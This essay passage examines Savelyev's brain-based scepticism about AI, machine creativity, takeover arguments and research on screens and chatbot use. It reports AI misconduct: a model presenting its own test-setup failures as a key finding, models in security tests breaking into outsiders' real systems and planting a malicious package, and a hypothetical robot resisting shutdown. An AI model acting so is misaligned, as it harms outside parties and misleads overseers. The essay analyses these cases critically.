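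Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, texted her first impressions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here spreads information over a long string so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. She said the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, two standard tools in the field. She was also blunt about the paper's faults, finding it horribly written and many of its citations irrelevant.

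Hardly anyone had understood the proof when she wrote this, and researchers may yet find that the code is related to something familiar. The proof checker Lean has verified the result, so only its originality is in question. Aaronson lists other results from the same release that look original, including a faster way to multiply grids of numbers that works completely differently from earlier record holders.

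A verified proof isn't always evidence of originality, because checking that a proof works doesn't show how much of it rests on new ideas. Aaronson (2026) mocks the parrot label in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The paper reports Levent Alpöge's announcement in November that he had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where certain important functions equal zero. The version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, runs to 17.4 million lines.

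Models look much less inventive outside mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

In an earlier round of tests, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Savelyev's account doesn't predict this kind of mistake, which comes from bad judgment rather than a shortage of ideas.

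A likely reason for the difference is that mathematical proofs can be checked easily and reliably. A model can try many strange approaches, and a program like Lean rejects the ones that don't work. No program can check whether an experiment is worth running, so a model gets less correction when it settles on a familiar idea.

A defender of Savelyev could say that the models got their raw material from mathematicians, whose brains did have to grow new connections. That is true, but mathematicians also learn from other people's papers. A better reply is that people chose the questions. Riemann, Erdős and Khot posed the famous problems, and in August 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. If that remains so, it will be a limit on machine creativity.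 But a lack of synapse growth wouldn't explain it, because on Savelyev's account proving a theorem in a new way should need new connections as much as thinking of the theorem does.

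## His views on AI takeover, chatbots and digital devices

Savelyev's views on AI takeover are much harder to document than his views on neurons. No dated interview, transcript or recording has turned up in which he explains why the threat is a myth, dismisses AI as marketing, discusses ChatGPT or talks about children and gadgets. He often speaks in public, so he may well have done all of these things, but nobody can check what reasons he gives without his own words.

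It is also unclear whether chatbots changed his mind. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the 2023 edition of *The Poverty of the Brain* still includes his remark that creating AI takes "faith in miracles". This is weak evidence that he stood by it, because Savelyev wrote the preface for the second edition and the 2023 text may be a reprint. His biological argument is about living neurons, so chatbots gave him little reason to revise it.

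### Would a dangerous machine need a brain?

Even if nobody can build brain-like AI, it does not follow that AI is no threat, because software can do serious harm without a brain-like mind. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

The premise is more plausible if limited to takeover. An AI would have to keep power while people tried to regain it. That seems to require long-term planning and something like a motive, and a defender of Savelyev could say that only living creatures have motives.

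In *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev traces much of human behavior to instincts and hormones that our ancestors, from fish to primates, acquired in the struggle to survive, eat and reproduce. He thinks a brain becomes idle once its owner has enough food, some reproductive success and a fairly secure place in the social order. A large language model has never had to eat, breed or outrank a rival, so perhaps it has no reason to seize power, however intelligent it becomes.

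Savelyev doesn't draw this conclusion in his passage on AI, but others have reached it by similar reasoning. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct or urge to dominate.

The usual reply is that a machine can acquire such aims from an ordinary task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. Money, computing power and access to other systems would also help with almost any task.

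Russell's robot is dangerous only if it gives weight to fetching the coffee and to very little else. A robot that gave enough weight to the instruction "stop when told" would stop. The disagreement is therefore partly about how real AI systems behave when completing a task would mean exceeding a limit, and there is now some evidence on that.

### Break-ins during security tests

AI companies test their models' hacking skills by giving them a simulated network to attack. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a model broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. One of them put a malicious package in a public repository from which programmers download ready-made code.

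Anthropic examined the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and judged the behavior misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but they gave it too little weight and recklessly carried on with the task.

Large language models have little in common with the brain, as Kugaevskikh told RT, but these ones still got into other people's computers. A task and poor judgment about when to stop were enough, without hunger or a wish for status. This is roughly what Russell's example would suggest, although the models were overstepping a limit they had misjudged, not resisting an attempt to switch them off.

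The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. People had told the models to attack something, and a human mistake gave them the opportunity. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases, whereas an AI trying to take over would presumably hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep its gains against determined opposition, which the tests weren't designed to measure. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, so an outside investigation would be more convincing.

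A defender of Savelyev could blame this on careless engineers using a powerful tool, and may be right. But engineers will make mistakes again, and how much damage follows will depend on what the software does. Anyone who calls the threat a myth needs a reason to expect that the damage will always stay small, and the software's lack of a brain doesn't provide that reason.

### Piradov's opposite view

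Another brain specialist, the neurologist Mikhail Piradov, believes that AI will destroy humanity. He is a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences and director of the Russian Center of Neurology and Neurosciences. The Moskva news agency reported his remarks from a press conference on brain health and longevity, held for International Neurologist's Day.

His main reason is speed. He said that if AI's development escapes society's control, the algorithms will think and solve problems faster than people do and "simply won't need us", even though people call AI a blessing and expect to remain more creative than it is. This scenario doesn't require a machine to resemble a brain, so Savelyev's biological argument wouldn't rule it out even if every step were correct.

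Piradov's argument also has gaps. Not needing someone is no reason to kill them, and people mostly leave beetles alone even though they don't need most species. The argument works better if the harm is a side effect, since clearing land has wiped out species that people had nothing against. Piradov didn't make this point in the reported remarks, and he didn't explain how AI would escape control or how likely that is.

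He also moved between predicting outright that AI will lead to humanity's destruction and saying that it will do so if people lose control of it. Someone who expects people to keep control could accept the second claim and still be fairly optimistic.

Piradov added that AI has already made more than 180 occupations disappear and that about as many may soon follow. The agency's report gives no source for this, and it is hard to believe. In 2016 the economist James Bessen found that of the roughly 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. AI may well affect jobs faster than earlier technology did, but an occupation can lose many workers without disappearing.

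Piradov was giving an opinion and cited no study, so his rank in the Academy shouldn't count for much here. He and Savelyev both know a great deal about brains but disagree completely about the danger. Their disagreement is understandable, because the danger depends mostly on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, and neither man's specialty covers that.

### Screens and children's brains

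*The Poverty of the Brain* suggests why Savelyev might worry about gadgets. In his account, the brain constantly tries to save energy, and people find this so pleasant that they will waste any amount of talent to do it. He says that contented people settle on the sofa in front of the television, which stimulates the brain with an imitation of life. Savelyev believes that long idleness of this kind hardens the brain's blood vessels, and that people hardly notice because their self-esteem rises as their intellect declines.

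Readers could replace the television in Savelyev's passage with a phone and get a familiar complaint about digital devices, but that would be their own inference. The passage contains no measurements of how screens affect children or anyone else.

Lara Flogie Kurbus (2025), a doctor at the University Medical Centre in Maribor, Slovenia, reviewed the evidence in *Otroški možgani v dobi zaslonov* (roughly, "Children's Brains in the Age of Screens") and concluded that the effects of digital devices on children's brain development and cognition are not clear-cut. Flogie Kurbus still thinks that devices affect attention, memory and the control of emotions.

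Much of the best data comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which has followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. In 2022 Bruno Sauce, Torkel Klingberg and colleagues used it to study screen time and intelligence. They had test results for 9,855 children at the start and for 5,169 of them two years later. They adjusted for family background and genetic differences linked to cognitive ability, which earlier studies had mostly ignored.

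At the start, children who spent more time watching videos or socializing online scored slightly lower, while gaming made no difference. Over the following two years, children who played more video games gained more. A child whose gaming time was one standard deviation above average gained 0.17 standard deviations more than a child with average gaming time, or about 2.5 points on an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points. Socializing online had no effect. Watching videos also seemed to help, but that result disappeared when the researchers adjusted for parents' education instead of a broader measure of family background.

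The result depends on which adjustment the researchers choose, so it deserves some suspicion. The children also estimated their own screen time, which people do badly. Nobody assigned them to play games or not, so children who were about to improve anyway may have been drawn to games. The study provides no evidence about toddlers, or about chatbots, which hardly any child used when the researchers collected the data. Still, if ordinary screen use at this age seriously damaged intelligence, a study this large would probably have found some sign of it.

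In 2024 Samson Nivins, Klingberg and colleagues looked for effects on the brain itself, using scans taken over four years in the same study. Gaming, watching videos and using social media did not change the growth of the cortex. Heavy users of social media showed a slightly different pattern in the cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain that helps control movement, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter. They still recommended a longer follow-up because the gap seemed to be widening toward the end.

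Savelyev's objections to brain scans don't apply to this one. He is scornful of functional MRI, which uses blood flow and oxygen to infer which areas are active, and PET, which follows a radioactive tracer. He complains that people's blood vessels differ, so a local change may reflect the vessels and not the neurons. He also says that nobody has properly compared the active areas found in living people with microscopic study of the same people's brains after death. Until someone does, he gives the results the same scientific value as IQ, a value he evidently considers low.

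The complaint about blood vessels is reasonable when researchers compare different people, but weaker when they compare the same person at rest and during a task. It doesn't apply to Nivins and colleagues, who measured the size of brain structures, which doesn't depend on blood flow. If Savelyev thinks that gadgets stunt children's brains, he would have to answer this kind of evidence.

### Leaving the thinking to a chatbot

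If the brain tries to save energy, as Savelyev claims, people should readily let ChatGPT do tiring mental work for them. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied what happens when they do, in a paper titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. In the study, 54 adults wrote short essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help.

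Signals in different parts of the brain were most strongly linked in the people who wrote unaided and least strongly in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

Newspapers and social media turned this into a story about brain damage, which the experiment didn't show. A brain doing less work will show less activity. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers took ChatGPT away in a fourth session. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker links than people who had written unaided all along. But only nine people made that switch, and the comparison group had already written unaided three times, so practice could explain at least some of the difference.

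Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School argues in *Against "Brain Damage"* that the harm comes from thoughtlessly handing over one's thinking, not from AI itself. He cites an experiment with high school students in Turkey that is stronger evidence on learning than the essay study. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, who published it in 2025, randomly assigned classes totaling nearly a thousand students to practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without GPT-4, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints and withheld answers did 127% better in practice than those without GPT-4 and about the same on the exam.

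So the ordinary chatbot did harm learning, and a fairly simple change to it removed most of the harm. But the experiment covered only a few lessons at one school, and it can't show whether the students would have caught up later.

Vyacheslav Dubynin, a neurobiologist and professor at Moscow State University, gave a stronger warning. RT reported on October 1, 2026 that he thinks handing too many hard tasks to AI can, within a few weeks, weaken the brain's ability to do them. He thinks this may affect the default mode network, a set of brain areas especially active when people turn to their own memories and reflections, and may make deep creative work worse. He worries most about children, teenagers and young adults. He said heavy use could slow the growth of their IQ and emotional intelligence and weaken their reading, writing, mathematics and ability to spot fakes.

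Dubynin and Savelyev would probably agree that a brain needs hard work. But Savelyev dismisses PET, functional MRI and IQ, so he could hardly accept Dubynin's explanation. Researchers identified the default mode network with PET and functional MRI, and Dubynin's forecast about children is partly about IQ.

RT's report cites no study for Dubynin's warning. The Turkish experiment gives some support to the part about mathematics, and a medical study gives some to his claim that skills can fade in weeks. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The patients were different in the two periods, and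 the doctors may have been busier in the second, so the AI may not be the whole cause of the drop.

Dubynin advises people to give AI only routine work and to keep creative tasks and decisions for themselves. This is sensible for students, who are supposed to be learning the hard part. It may not be enough for the Polish doctors, because looking for growths is among their most routine tasks, and they still need to be able to do it without AI.
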